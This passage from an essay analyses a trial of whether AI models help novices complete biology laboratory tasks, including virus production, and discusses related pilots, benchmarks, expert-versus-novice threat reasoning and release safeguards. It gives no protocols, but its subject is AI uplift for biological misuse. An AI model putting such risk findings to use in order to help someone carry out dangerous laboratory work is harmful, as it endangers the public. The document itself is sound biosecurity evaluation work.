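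People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model arm for 21 of them. (Active Site's summary says 16 of 17.) The steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who reaches the fifth has usually passed the first four. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

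### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were far too high. There were only nine completions in total, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result.

Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to completion rates of about 12% and 17%. So if models had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three.

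The result counts against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. That excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters predicted, the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for, and the 10-point minimum that Gupta and colleagues proposed for material uplift. A smaller gain could still matter if many people tried.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others, and it allows for some participants being more able than others. For a typical task of this kind, AI is estimated to multiply the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate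 is 1.32, even though slightly fewer people completed it with AI than without, because the pooled model gives weight to the AI group's better results in cell culture and virus production.

These are probably the best estimates from the trial, but the researchers decided to pool the tasks only after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are a small basis for predicting a sixth. A new trial would need about 2,500 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.32-fold increase from 6.6%. It would be more practical to use easier tasks or measure outcomes step by step.

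The few completions also seem to have come from unusually capable people. If success at each task were independent, about 1% of the control arm would have completed all three core tasks (55% × 18% × 12%), but the actual figure was more than five times higher. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus, but ability probably mattered too. People who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, while heavier use of the models didn't reliably predict success.

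### Getting information and getting it right

People with models did fewer web searches than the control arm and spent more time with the models than on any single website, yet they found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does. For the student separating spinach pigments, a short video of someone touching the extract to the plate might be more useful than a page of instructions, and a browsing model could find her that video.

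The DNA assembly task shows the problems with information more directly. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

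This was also the task on which the researchers had expected models to help most. They had planned for success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, but fewer than one in five people succeeded in either arm. By contrast, more than half of the internet-only novices succeeded at cell culture, which people usually learn by watching someone experienced. These results count against the view that only a lack of practical skill stops novices, because many of them acquired the skill and then failed at a task that depended heavily on choosing the right materials. They also count against the idea that a model reliably gives novices the information they need.

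Search might have corrected some of the bad advice, but not all of it. A general method for joining DNA is easy to look up, but no web page would have contained the answer to which of the supplied fragments to join, because that problem was specific to the trial. A model had to work it out from the sequences participants gave it.

Hong and colleagues' analysis of search covers only what participants looked up themselves. People who did more YouTube searches were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the association was not significant. It looked stronger in the control arm (an odds ratio of 1.62) than among people with models (1.08). This would be expected if a model partly replaces searching, but the difference between the arms could easily be due to chance.

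The paper doesn't report whether the models could browse. If they could, the modest uplift already includes whatever search added; otherwise, the trial provides no direct evidence about browsing.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Only one laboratory study is known to have used a browsing model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes this pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, in which ten staff volunteers with no laboratory experience spent three days getting bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five had only the internet. The other five also had OpenAI's o1 model and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode.

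On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without. Even the larger first-attempt gap would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

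The researchers' observations are more useful than the scores. In earlier sessions, volunteers used a video and voice version of ChatGPT, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 with deep research seemed to solve this. Search could be the reason, since a browsing model can look up a manual, but the switch also changed the model and how people communicated with it. Participants then complained that reading the long, detailed answers slowed their work.

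Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, but acknowledged that the protocols were fairly basic. It later co-sponsored the larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The pilot's tasks were probably too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, and Active Site's core sequence was too hard.

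The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The laboratory work tested whether the protocols were feasible, so the result is better evidence about planning than about novices' practical skill. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also states that protocols written by models have proved feasible to implement in a laboratory.

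Transformer also mentions internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Their success would be important evidence against the idea that novices can't do such work because they lack tacit knowledge, though it wouldn't show uplift without a control group.

### Are the results out of date?

The participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. More capable models have come out since, and no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published.

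The best evidence on what newer models might change comes from the trial's chat transcripts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) present an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and report that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, an older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

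This strengthens the objection that the trial is out of date, because the newer models did better on a task where bad advice had held people back. If a lack of correct advice was the main obstacle, repeating the trial would probably find more uplift. But a novice with the right fragments still has to assemble them, notice when something has failed and work out why, so better transcripts can't show how many more people would finish.

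Newer models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so search would probably have helped less than better judgement about which evidence mattered.

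Reilly and colleagues marked agents against the decisions each laboratory had made, so an agent may have lost marks for a different but sensible choice. Their tasks, from drug discovery and genomics, were also less routine than Active Site's. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that a repeat of the trial would find no uplift. However, they do suggest that a novice who follows a 2026 model's advice could still go wrong when an experiment fails for an unfamiliar reason.

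The control arm's results won't go out of date as quickly. A future trial with better models could use the same tasks and compare its results with this trial's, if it recruits similar people and keeps AI out of its control arm as effectively.

### Novices or experts

Critics also argue that the trial studied the wrong people. They expect trained biologists to benefit from a dangerous model before novices do, because trained biologists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Some past attackers had such training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and US investigators concluded that a biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. If developers wait for novices to succeed before strengthening safeguards, they may already have given substantial help to more capable people.

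The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts, and so probably far more novices who would want to cause harm. How much this matters depends on how much a model raises each group's chance of success. Suppose there are 1,000 ill-intentioned novices for every ill-intentioned expert, and a model raises a novice's chance from 0.001% to 0.002% and an expert's from 5% to 10%. The model then adds 0.01 expected successes among the novices and 0.05 from the single expert. If it raised the novices' chance to 0.02% instead, they would account for 0.19 and the expert would matter less. (All these figures are invented.)

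Nobody knows the real figures, so it makes sense to study both novices and experts. The critics are probably right that uplift would show up earlier among experts, which makes expert trials more useful as an early warning. Novice trials are better suited to thresholds about novices, such as OpenAI's High level. Active Site's null result does not rule out uplift for a graduate student who is stuck on one step of a project they otherwise understand.

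The essay on the trial published by METR recommends studying experts too, but says such studies will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are designing something new. They also differ more from one another than novices do, so a simple comparison between two small groups is unreliable. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert work both with and without a model, as some of Scale AI's novices did.

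Search might also help experts in different ways. They usually know the technical vocabulary and the main sources, so they need less help finding a standard protocol. But they are better able to use an obscure paper once a model has found it, and to notice when the model has misread it.

### Trials and release decisions

The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. The METR essay concludes that developers can't run a study like this before every release. It proposes roughly two large trials a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still informative about real laboratory work. Developers would keep running those benchmarks for individual releases.

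As the essay acknowledges, this works only if a developer can reverse a release. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model if a trial finds it more dangerous than expected, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The essay also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since effective filters can take months to develop.

The essay takes the result as evidence that current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But it warns that trials may underestimate what a model can do for someone who uses it well. For example, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. It is unclear how much this mattered, since people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Participants were also doing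 a paid job, whereas a determined attacker might persist longer or build better tools around the model.

### How the written and laboratory results can both be right

The laboratory results seem to contradict the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks. In Anthropic's planning trials, which gave participants up to two days, people with Claude 4 models also made far fewer critical errors. Better models can't explain the difference, because all these trials used models from the same period.

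A more likely explanation is that a model can do most of a written task by itself. If it produces the right answer, the participant only has to recognise it and copy it down. In a laboratory, the participant also has to carry out the advice, and a single contaminated sample can ruin several days of work. Ho and Berg therefore thought that physical trials were probably needed to answer the sceptics.

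Practical difficulty alone would reduce the gain in percentage points without changing the ratio of success rates, as in the earlier calculation of a misuser's chances. If a model raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 60%, and 15% of those with a correct plan can carry it out, the success rate rises from 3% to 9%. The chance of success still triples, but a trial of 153 people could easily miss a gain of 6 points.

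More time could also shrink the ratio. A participant in a written trial may get a few hours and no feedback, whereas Active Site's novices had eight weeks and could see from failed experiments that something was wrong. In the last row of this invented example, many people in the control arm eventually corrected their plans.

| | Internet only | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
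| Correct written plan | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Laboratory success, plans unchanged | 3% | 9% | 6 points | 3.0 |
| Laboratory success after weeks of corrections | 7.5% (50% × 15%) | 9.8% (65% × 15%) | 2.3 points | 1.3 |

The cell culture results fit this explanation fairly well, since people with models succeeded sooner and many of the others caught up. The DNA assembly results need a different explanation, because the models' advice on that task was often wrong. Written tests can miss this weakness if their questions are well defined and use technical language, because a novice in a laboratory has to decide what to ask and which details to give the model.

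If the control arm catches up because it has more time, search may affect a project's speed more than its chance of success. The time saved would matter more to someone who would otherwise give up after a week than to someone willing to spend months reading.
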